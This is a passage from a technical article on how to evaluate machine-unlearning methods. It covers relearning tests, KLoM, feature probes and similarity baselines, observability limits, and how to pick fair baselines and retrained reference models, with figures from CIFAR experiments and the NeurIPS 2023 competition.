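and measure the performance of each mixture as t goes from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low all the way, the networks are linearly connected. A high-loss barrier separated the original network from the retrained one, even though both had started from the same random parameters. There was no barrier between the original and SCRUB's network.

Distance predicted resistance to relearning better than connectivity did. One of the new methods that Siddiqui and colleagues tried deliberately builds a barrier but moves the network only a short way, and on CIFAR-10 it resisted relearning less well than methods that moved the network further. Connectivity is also uninformative for simple models. In the two-weight case, the weights in every mixture of (−1, 3) and (1, 1) add up to 2, so every mixture fits the retain example perfectly.

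A network that fine-tuning has barely moved is close to the original and probably connected to it, so both properties predict that it still holds the forget set's effect. In these experiments plain fine-tuning on the retain set failed to unlearn at all. Adding weight decay eventually lowered forget-set accuracy, but much of the loss was reversible:

| Passes of fine-tuning with weight decay | Forget-set accuracy | After ten more passes without weight decay |
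|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| 30 | 77.8% | 93.6% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 82.2% |
| 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% |

Both rounds of training used the same retained photographs, so turning off the weight decay was enough to bring labels back. Somewhere between 50 and 100 passes, the network's score matched the retrained network's, and a developer who stopped there would have concluded that the unlearning had worked. If this phase used the Adam optimiser, as the original training did, that would help explain why weight decay acted much faster than in the earlier calculation, because Adam rescales each parameter's step so that even a weak, steady pull can move the parameter.

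Adding random noise to every weight before fine-tuning worked much faster. After one pass on the retain set, forget-set accuracy was 43.5%, and further training raised it only to 61.1%. But test accuracy ended at about 90%, compared with almost 94% for the barely changed network in the first row. In general, the methods that best resisted relearning had the lowest test accuracy.

Distance from the original model is still only a warning sign, because a network can move away from that model without getting closer to the retrained one. This happened with the fine-tuned vision transformer of Dolgova and colleagues.

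### Missing targets and KLoM

An average score can also hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose the forget set contains three photographs, and retrained networks give their correct labels probabilities of 95%, 40% and 2%. Gradient ascent keeps lowering all three probabilities, at different speeds, for as long as it runs. Whenever the developers stop it, some probabilities will be below the retrained networks' values and others will still be above them.

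*Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) calls this the missing targets problem, because nobody knows the right output for a forget example without retraining. The paper tracked individual CIFAR-10 images while SCRUB ran and found that many reached the range of retrained outputs and then left it. By contrast, retain-set fine-tuning hardly changes the outputs for forget examples. It would leave all three photographs in the example near 100%, which is about right for the first but far too high for the third.

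Language models have the same problem. In a post about the method, Georgiev, Park and colleagues pick a line from Harry Potter about telephone calls and shouting that could have come from another novel. A model retrained without the books might still reproduce it, so pushing the line's probability towards zero would be a mistake.

Their measure, KLoM (KL divergence of margins), checks each example against its own target. The margin is roughly how far a network's score for the correct label exceeds its scores for the others. The researchers make 100 retrained networks and 100 unlearned ones, collect the margins that each group gives to an example x, and compute:

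KLoM(x) = KL divergence of the unlearned margins from the retrained margins

A value of 0 means the two distributions are the same. If both are normal with the same variance, the formula reduces to the squared difference between their averages, divided by twice the variance. For example, retrained margins averaging 1 and unlearned margins averaging 4, both with a variance of 1, give 3² / 2 = 4.5. Georgiev and colleagues report the 95th percentile as well as the average, separately for forget, retain and validation images, because a good average can hide a few badly wrong examples.

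KLoM also detects a failure that U-LiRA, the strong membership test that Cadet and colleagues used, misses. In the version described here, an attacker gets an unlearned network's output for one image and guesses whether the image came from the forget set or from a validation set that no network trained on. If the network answers at random, the attacker can't tell the two kinds of image apart, so the network gets a perfect score. KLoM would give it a very poor score, because retrained networks do not answer at random.

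Unlearning is much easier when a retrained network's outputs are available as targets, although a developer who has a retrained network doesn't need to unlearn. Georgiev and colleagues fine-tuned the original network to reproduce these outputs on the forget set and a small sample of the retain set. The resulting network was close to a retrained one on all three groups of images and took less than 5% of the computation. Partial retraining needed more than 60% to do equally well on the forget set.

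Their practical method therefore predicts the targets:

estimated retrained output for x = original output for x − sum of the forget examples' estimated effects on x

The effects include each example's effect on itself, which is the memorisation score, and its effect on other examples. Using only each example's effect on itself worked for random forget sets but did worse when the forget examples were related. Estimating the effects accurately took between 1,000 and 40,000 training runs on subsets of the data. The researchers don't count these runs as part of the computation for unlearning, because they are done once and serve every later request. An estimate that used a thousandth of the computation gave worse results. The missing targets can therefore be approximated without retraining for each request, but only after many training runs in advance.

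### How a retrained model treats a removed class

When unlearning removes an entire class, the unlearned model should match the retrained model's probabilities for the remaining labels as well as its 0% accuracy on the forget set. A network retrained without cats will probably give a photograph of a cat a high probability of "dog" and a low probability of "lorry". An unlearned network can also score 0% on cats but distribute its probability among the other labels quite differently.

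*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) uses this difference in a membership attack based on the probability of the class nearest to the removed one. Existing class-removal methods were vulnerable to the attack because they addressed only the removed label. The thesis proposes a fine-tuning target that redistributes the removed label's probability proportionally among the remaining classes, then shifts it towards the most similar ones. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the gap to retrained networks by 46% on the new attack and 19% on U-LiRA, compared with the best earlier method.

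### New output layers on old features

The last layer of a classifier turns internal features into a score for each label, and changing that layer alone is enough to pass an accuracy test. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports that fine-tuning only the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network on the nine retained classes reduced accuracy on the removed class to 0%, with 93.2% accuracy on the others. This left the features unchanged. Fine-tuning the whole network left accuracy on the removed class at 47.7%, so it looked worse by this measure despite changing more of the network.

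To find out what the features still contain, researchers freeze them and fit a new output layer using all the data, including the forget set. These are the results for one removed CIFAR-10 class, from *An Illusion of Unlearning?*:

| Network | Accuracy on the removed class | With a new output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 77.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 47.7% | 89.7% |
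| Random relabelling | 0.0% | 92.5% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% |

The second row shows that features learned from nine classes are good enough to recognise most of the tenth, so recovering 75% of the removed class is no evidence that SCRUB left anything behind. Random relabelling and fine-tuning did keep more than retraining would have. With one class removed from CIFAR-100, the retrained network's features reached 85.2%, higher than the original's 75.0% and every unlearning method tested. Without the retrained network for comparison, all of those methods would have seemed to fail at removing the class.

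The paper nevertheless treats a lower score as better and recommends methods that score far below the retrained model. One of them reduced the new layer's accuracy on the removed CIFAR-10 class to 31.2%. That may suit a developer who wants the class to be hard to relearn, but it is a poor imitation of a network that was never trained on the class.

### The spread of retrained features

Independently retrained networks also have different features, so comparing an unlearned model with only one of them can make ordinary variation look like a failure to unlearn. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten networks without one CIFAR-10 class and used the differences among them as a baseline. Their main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares which images two networks represent as similar. It equals 1 if the patterns of similarity are the same.

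On the removed class, feature similarity between pairs of retrained networks ranged from 0.78 to 0.84. An eleventh retrained network, held back as a check, scored 0.80. The original network averaged 0.58 against the retrained networks, and SCRUB's network averaged 0.52. SCRUB had therefore made the features less like retrained ones, even though its network had 0% accuracy on the forget set and 99% on the retain set. All seven unlearning methods fell outside the retrained range.

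Some of these differences were already visible in the outputs. A membership attack scored 26.3% on the held-back retrained network, 40.2% on SCRUB's network and 4.9% on Selective Synaptic Dampening's. Yong and colleagues count low scores as good, but compared with retraining, SCRUB's score is too high and Selective Synaptic Dampening's is too low. Part of what they attribute to the limits of output tests comes from not comparing the scores with the retrained network's.

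In another test, the networks were trained on five images of the removed class to see how many passes they needed to recognise 90% of that class again. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached 90%, in 44 to 48 passes, by which time their accuracy on the other classes had dropped below 58%. Networks unlearned with Selective Synaptic Dampening took 25 to 35 passes and kept about 80% accuracy on the other classes. But features unlike those of retrained networks can also make relearning harder. Networks unlearned with Amnesiac, whose features were among the least similar, with a CKA of 0.09, never recovered the class in three attempts.

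### Features that retraining would have learned

Dolgova and colleagues show why a difference in features can matter even when all the predictions agree. For example, suppose two models each multiply one feature by one output weight. The first has a feature of 1 and a weight of 2, and the second has a feature of 2 and a weight of 1, so both predict 2. One gradient step on the output weight alone, towards a label of 1 with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, lowers the first model's weight by 0.1 and the second's by 0.2. The models then predict 1.9 and 1.6. The researchers show that, in general, the disagreement after such steps, summed over all the examples, depends exactly on how much the models' feature similarities differ.

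In their CIFAR-100 experiment with the vision transformer, most of the eight methods they tested did well on the standard measures. The researchers then froze each network's features and fitted a new output layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower:

| Network | Retrained features missing | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.3% |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.7% |
| Influence Unlearning | 0.050 | 89.7% |
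| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 0.139 | 79.6% |
| AMUN | 0.151 | 78.0% |
| Random relabelling | 0.160 | 75.5% |

Fine-tuning on the retain set lowered accuracy by more than ten points on a task unrelated to the forget set. Removing the data did not itself cause the drop, since the retrained network did slightly better than the original. To test whether the missing features were responsible, Dolgova and colleagues added them back to a network unlearned with SalUn. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, while adding random features did not.

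Influence Unlearning adjusts the parameters using an estimate of how removing the forget set would change them. On flowers, it came closest to the retrained model, but its features were almost the same as those of the original network, which also did well. A test of usefulness on new tasks would therefore rank the original network near the top, even though it has unlearned nothing. When the researchers fitted new output layers using half of the forget set, Influence Unlearning and the original network again differed from the other methods, probably because features so close to the original's make the forgotten images easy to recover.

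AMUN, which fine-tunes on copies of the forget images, altered slightly so that the original network mislabels them, had the opposite result. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny used it to remove a random tenth of CIFAR-10 and found that even strong membership attacks then did no better than guessing. The two results don't conflict, because the flower test used different data and a different forget set, but a model's success against an attack on its outputs doesn't show what its features are like.

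### Deletions that leave no visible sign

Even when an example is perfectly deleted, a model's outputs sometimes don't show it. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained 502 models, leaving out one example at a time, and tried to detect each omission with a membership attack. For 7.8% of the examples, the attack succeeded only when it used internal features that the output layer ignores. For others, it failed with every set of features they tried. If a test finds no change after unlearning, the method may therefore have failed, or the test may be unable to detect that example's removal.

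Whether an audit detects a deletion also depends on how the auditor summarises the outputs. In a simpler experiment, a model learned to generate 256 combinations of colour and shape, and the researchers retrained it without each combination in turn. They drew 1,020 outputs from each retrained model and required a test to detect at least 90% of true deletions, with at most 5% false alarms for any other deletion. Counting the combinations met this standard for all 256, while counting colours and shapes separately in the same outputs met it for none.

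They also prove a limit on tests that compute a weighted sum of shared features for each example. Let ρ be the largest response to the wrong deletion as a share of the response to the right one. To cover n examples, the test needs at least this many independent features:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

With n = 256 and ρ = 0.25, the test needs 16 features. It needs 256 features if it must not respond to wrong deletions at all.

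Fine-tuning on the retain set met the standard for success on 52% of the requests when there were 16 combinations, and on none when there were 64 or 256. Gradient ascent removed the requested combination every time, but it distorted the rest so much that it also caused false alarms every time. According to the paper's abstract, only retraining covered every request, but the results include five other configurations that covered all 256 combinations after 800 updates, so longer training can evidently help on a problem this small.

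### When outputs are enough

People who use a classifier or a speech service see its answers but not its features, so differences in the features may not matter to them. Yong and colleagues accept that output measures remain useful when outsiders can only query a model. Georgiev and colleagues describe a form of unlearning that leaves the parameters unchanged and subtracts the forget set's estimated effect from each answer. Its outputs were close to those of retrained networks for almost all images.

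The objection is sound if users can access the model only through an interface, nobody trains it further, and the tested outputs include everything users can obtain. If the service returns probabilities, for example, the test has to cover those too, or the attack on neighbouring classes will still work.

Comparing output scores is not enough once anyone can change the model. If the parameters are published, outsiders can fit a new output layer or resume training. The developer can also undo the unlearning by accident, because an ordinary update on retained data is the same procedure that restored the aeroplane labels. Privacy law may also require removing the original parameters, which correcting the model's answers does not do.

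The outputs matter most to the narrator while the company keeps its model private and unchanged. A listener cares whether the service speaks in the narrator's voice. Matching a retrained model's features would not prevent that, because the retrained model can imitate the voice too. The features become important if the company releases the model or keeps training it, because other people's recordings were enough to bring back a suppressed voice in experiments by Kim, Kang and colleagues.

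## Choosing baselines and reference models for an unlearning test

Before testing an unlearning method, developers need to write down what they claim it does. The narrator's company could claim that the recordings no longer influence its model, or that the model no longer speaks in the narrator's voice. A method can achieve either without the other, so the claim determines which models to include in the comparison and which scores count as good.

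### From the claim to the reference

The reference for a claim about influence is a group of retrained models, because a single model can't show how much retrained models differ. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own tests. If the training runs are independent, a new retrained model has a 2/(n + 1) chance of scoring outside the range of n earlier ones, which is one in three with five models and one in ten with nineteen. Five models are therefore enough to reveal a large discrepancy, but a score one or two points outside their range is weak evidence of failure.

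For a claim about behaviour, the reference is a written target. The company might require that generated speech resemble the narrator no more than a stranger's voice does, and that at most 3% of its words be wrong. It should set these limits before it sees any results, and test with recordings it did not use for unlearning.

The test should also try to bring out the behaviour in more than one way. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove knowledge of real people, landmarks and other concepts from a model that answers questions about images. One method, RMU, cut accuracy on new pictures of these concepts from 74.9% to 4.5%, but accuracy on text-only questions about the same concepts fell only from 79.9% to 74.1%.

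Retrained models are still worth reporting alongside a behavioural target because they show how much removing the data achieves by itself. Removing the data does almost nothing to stop voice imitation but prevents nearly all leaks of phone numbers. If the retrained models meet the target, the developer can use one method to pursue both claims, matching retraining and meeting the target.

A measure chosen to test one unlearning claim can mislead about another. For example, Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a failed membership attack is not evidence that a behaviour is gone.

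### What each comparison model is for

| Model | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The result of doing nothing | How far a good method should move the scores |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | The effect of further training alone | Whether traces of the forget set remain |
| Several retrained models | The results to expect if the forget set had never been used | Whether the person asking for removal would be satisfied |

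Comparing the original model with the retrained one also shows whether there is anything to remove. Khan and colleagues required the original model to be at least 15 percentage points more accurate on the forget set than the retrained model, with retain-set accuracies within three points of each other. One benchmark about invented people failed this check because the original model answered only 18.9% of the forget questions correctly and the retrained one 6.2%, a gap too small for comparing methods.

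Comparing the unlearned model with the original shows whether the method helped at all. Khan and colleagues made 234 unlearned models, of which 170 kept a retain-set accuracy of at least 70%. Of those, 132 were closer than the original to the retrained model's accuracies, but 159 were further than the original from the retrained model's internal activations.

Fine-tuning is most informative when it copies the training steps in the method being tested. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Nearly 1,200 teams wrote methods for removing the influence of people's photographs from a network that estimates age. One leading entry added random noise to the network and then trained it for four passes over the retain set. Running the same four passes without the noise would show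 how much the noise contributed.

### Why beating an untuned baseline proves little

The competition's fine-tuning baseline made one pass over the retain set with a step size of 0.001. It left forget-set accuracy at 93.6%, compared with 85.6% after retraining. When the organisers later compared the leading entries with five published methods, they tried 15 or 27 settings for each of the five but listed no search for fine-tuning. A method may beat this baseline only because it trains for longer or takes larger steps.

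Tuning can greatly change how closely fine-tuning matches retraining. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned at fixed settings, which left accuracy on random CIFAR-100 forget images at 99.9%, about 25 points above retraining. Cadet and colleagues searched 300 configurations and got 55%, the same as their retrained network, with test accuracy only one point lower. The two groups' networks differed in other ways, but a new method could easily beat the first baseline and lose to the second.

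Across nine combinations of network and dataset, tuned fine-tuning and Masked-Small-Gradients tied for first place at matching the retrained networks' accuracies. But Masked-Small-Gradients did much worse on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, where its accuracy was 38% on both the forget set and the test set, 17 points below retraining. A simple membership attack could not detect this drop because the network was equally inaccurate on both sets.

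### Making the comparison fair

Equal compute means giving fine-tuning as much running time as the new method uses, including any preparation the developer must repeat for each request. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* gives fine-tuning the same 20 passes as the method it proposes, and tunes fine-tuning's step size over a hundredfold range.

Equal search means trying the same number of settings for each method, rather than using the same settings for all of them. Chew and colleagues compared RMU with a method called KL Min at two shared step sizes. RMU did clearly better at 0.00001, but KL Min did much better at 0.00005. Five of the eight earlier benchmarks they reviewed used one configuration for every method.

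Khan and colleagues found the same problem when they measured distance from a retrained model. On one set of questions, they compared methods at three step sizes. At the largest, fine-tuning came closest to the retrained model. At the middle one, a method that also raises the forget-set loss came closest, and at the smallest, SalUn did. A researcher who tested only one step size could have ranked any of the three first, depending on the size chosen.

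Published comparisons often try more settings for some methods than for others. Vahedifar and colleagues tried 12 settings for fine-tuning and 36 for Bad Teacher, which trains a model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the forget set. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) tunes its baselines to come close to the retrained model's accuracy, but its grids contain 36 combinations for sparse fine-tuning and 432 for SCRUB. Li and colleagues avoided a search by using the settings from each method's original paper, but their 23 methods do not include plain fine-tuning.

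The methods should also have the same access to the retain set. In the experiments by Vahedifar and colleagues, fine-tuning used all of it, while Bad Teacher used only a fixed tenth, plus the forget set. That favours fine-tuning, but the smaller search puts it at a disadvantage, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference comes from the methods. Running fine-tuning on the same tenth would remove the difference in retain-set access.

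Researchers must also choose what the search optimises. Alon and Dar use one objective for privacy and another for removing a bias, and both objectives also count errors on separate validation data. Fine-tuning should be tuned for the same objective as the method it is compared with. If that objective is closeness to retrained models, developers can tune on a practice forget set that has its own retrained models, fix the settings, and then test on a different forget set. The competition did something similar by recalculating the final ranking on a new split of the data.

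Every comparison should report test accuracy, since a damaged network can match the retrained forget-set accuracy by coincidence.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer removes 1,000 randomly chosen photographs from an image classifier, trains five reference models without them, and gets these results:

| Model | Forget-set accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 76% |
| Five retrained models | 73%, 74%, 75%, 76%, 77% | 75% on average |
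| Fine-tuned, one untuned run | 92% | 75% |
| New method | 20% | 71% |

An unlearning method should match the retrained models' forget-set accuracy rather than minimize it. The retrained models classify about 750 of the 1,000 photographs correctly, because they learned what such pictures show from the remaining data. The fine-tuned model classifies about 920 correctly, and the new method about 200. Both are far outside the retrained range, so neither result supports a claim that the photographs' influence is gone.

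The new method even makes the forget set easier to identify. An attacker with equal numbers of forget and unseen photographs, and their correct labels, could guess "forget set" whenever the model is wrong and "unseen" otherwise. Against the new method, this rule is right for 80% of the forget photographs and 71% of the unseen ones, or 75.5% overall. Against the fine-tuned model, the opposite rule works better and succeeds 58.5% of the time. Against an average retrained model, either rule succeeds 50% of the time.

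Suppose the developer tries 12 settings for fine-tuning, and the best gives 79% on the forget set and 73% on the test set. The forget-set result is two points above the highest retrained model, close enough that the developer would need more retrained models and a stronger test to judge it. Fine-tuning is now 4 points from the retrained average instead of 17, while the new method is 55 points away.

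Someone asking for removal might still prefer the new method. Suppose the classifier names people, and the forget set contains photographs of people who no longer want it to recognise them. If other photographs of them stay in the retain set, retrained models would still name them correctly in three out of four pictures, while the new method does so in one out of five. The competition report describes researchers who seek the lowest possible forget-set accuracy, whatever a retrained model would score.

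For these people, the right comparison is with a behavioural target, such as naming them correctly in at most 1% of photographs, including new ones. The new method misses that target too. If it still named them in 70% of new photographs, the 20% result would help them very little. The developer could fairly say that the method suppresses recognition in certain photographs, but should not call this deletion.

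### Checking the test itself

Errors in the test can look like successful or failed unlearning. Khan and colleagues checked their scoring program by measuring how often it accepted a deliberately wrong answer. When they left the answer options out of the prompt, a lenient program accepted the right letter 87% of the time and a wrong letter 84% of the time, so its scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

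They also reintroduced known coding errors one at a time. With correct code, training raised accuracy on the forget questions by 31 points more than on unseen questions. With an error that cut training to a single pass, the difference was two points, and the program finished without a warning. An unlearning method tested on that model would have had almost nothing to remove.

Changing the form of the questions can reveal answers that an unlearning method has hidden but not removed. In one experiment, Khan and colleagues first trained the models on several orderings of the answer options, so that they learned more than the position of the right answer. On one of two question sets, when the unlearned models got a forget question wrong, they got it right in every other ordering 25% of the time, compared with 6% for the retrained model. Without the retrained model for comparison, a reader might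 have taken the whole 25% as evidence of failed unlearning.

### Comparing distributions, and what it costs

The competition compared 512 unlearned models with 512 retrained ones on each forget photograph, using simple rules to tell the two groups apart by the model's confidence in the correct label. If a rule mistakes a share a of unlearned models for retrained ones, and a share b of retrained models for unlearned ones, then:

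estimated ε = the larger of ln((1 − δ − a)/b) and ln((1 − δ − b)/a)

With a = 10%, b = 20% and δ = 0, the two values are 1.5 and 2.1, so the estimate is 2.1. Guessing at random gives 0. The organisers kept the highest estimate for each photograph and halved its points for every additional 0.5 of ε. They averaged the points over the forget set and adjusted for accuracy:

final score = average points × (retain accuracy ÷ retrained model's) × (test accuracy ÷ retrained model's)

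Methods also had to finish in roughly a fifth of the time retraining takes. The organisers did not disclose the rules for telling models apart, so that teams could not design methods to defeat them. In their later analysis, methods with similar gaps in average accuracy often had very different forgetting scores.

The most thorough version of this evaluation repeats the comparison 20 times, each time with 1,024 newly trained original models and 1,024 retrained ones, for a total of 20,480 of each. Versions that reused models needed less compute, and all but one ranked the methods in the same order. The exception was the version used in the competition, which needed the least compute. It started every unlearning run from the same original model and underrated the winning method.

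The organisers point out that approximate unlearning loses its purpose if each use requires an evaluation that takes more compute than retraining. A developer could instead evaluate a method once and use it many times, but only if its performance carries over to new forget sets and datasets. The winning method did not transfer easily to a dataset of handwritten characters, where the organisers tried 27 settings and found none that worked well.

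### When retraining costs too much

When full retraining is impossible, *Position* recommends using the best available substitute and stating what it does and does not approximate. A company that makes claims only about its model's behaviour can test that behaviour against its target without a retrained model, but it won't know how much deletion alone would have achieved.

Developers can retrain smaller versions of the model several times and test the unlearning method on those. This provides a retrained reference but doesn't show that the result holds at full size. Settings may not carry over even between models of similar size. Khan and colleagues found that their smallest step size barely changed two of their models under most methods, but two of the methods ruined a third model at the same step size.

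Developers can know the expected result without retraining if they plant data before training. For example, if they insert a random six-digit code into the training data, a model trained without it should guess the code about once in a million attempts. Success on this test shows that an unlearning method can remove an isolated fact, but not how it handles facts that other documents support or skills that the model learned from many examples.

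Substitutes that repeat only the fine-tuning stage, such as those in TOFU and MUSE, provide little evidence about removing what a model learned in pretraining. Chew and colleagues applied the same unlearning settings to fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge in two models. The fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply within the first pass, while the pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly. They also point out that developers can undo fine-tuning without harming earlier knowledge by restoring the earlier parameters. However, they prove under certain assumptions that removing pretrained knowledge always damages some other knowledge.

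If the company kept a copy of the model saved before the forget set entered training, developers can use it as a reference with little compute. The forget set hasn't influenced this copy, but the copy also lacks everything the model later learned from retained data. Developers therefore can't tell which differences between the copy and the unlearned model come from the forget set.

An audit can also work without a reference model. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, treat the internal features of the forget examples as a mixture of features typical of training data and features typical of unseen data. Suppose one feature averages 10 on training examples, 4 on unseen examples and 5.5 on the forget set. The best-fitting mixture is three-quarters unseen, which the audit would report as 75% forgotten. The full method compares many features and repeats the calculation on resampled forget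 examples to show how stable the estimate is.

Sun and colleagues designed this audit because a failed membership attack doesn't prove forgetting, since unlearned examples may resemble neither training data nor ordinary unseen data. Their own estimate has the same problem, because no mixture of the two groups would fit such examples well. It also requires unseen data that is comparable with the forget set. For example, recordings of a narrator with an unusual voice might produce unusual features in any model, even one that had never trained on them.
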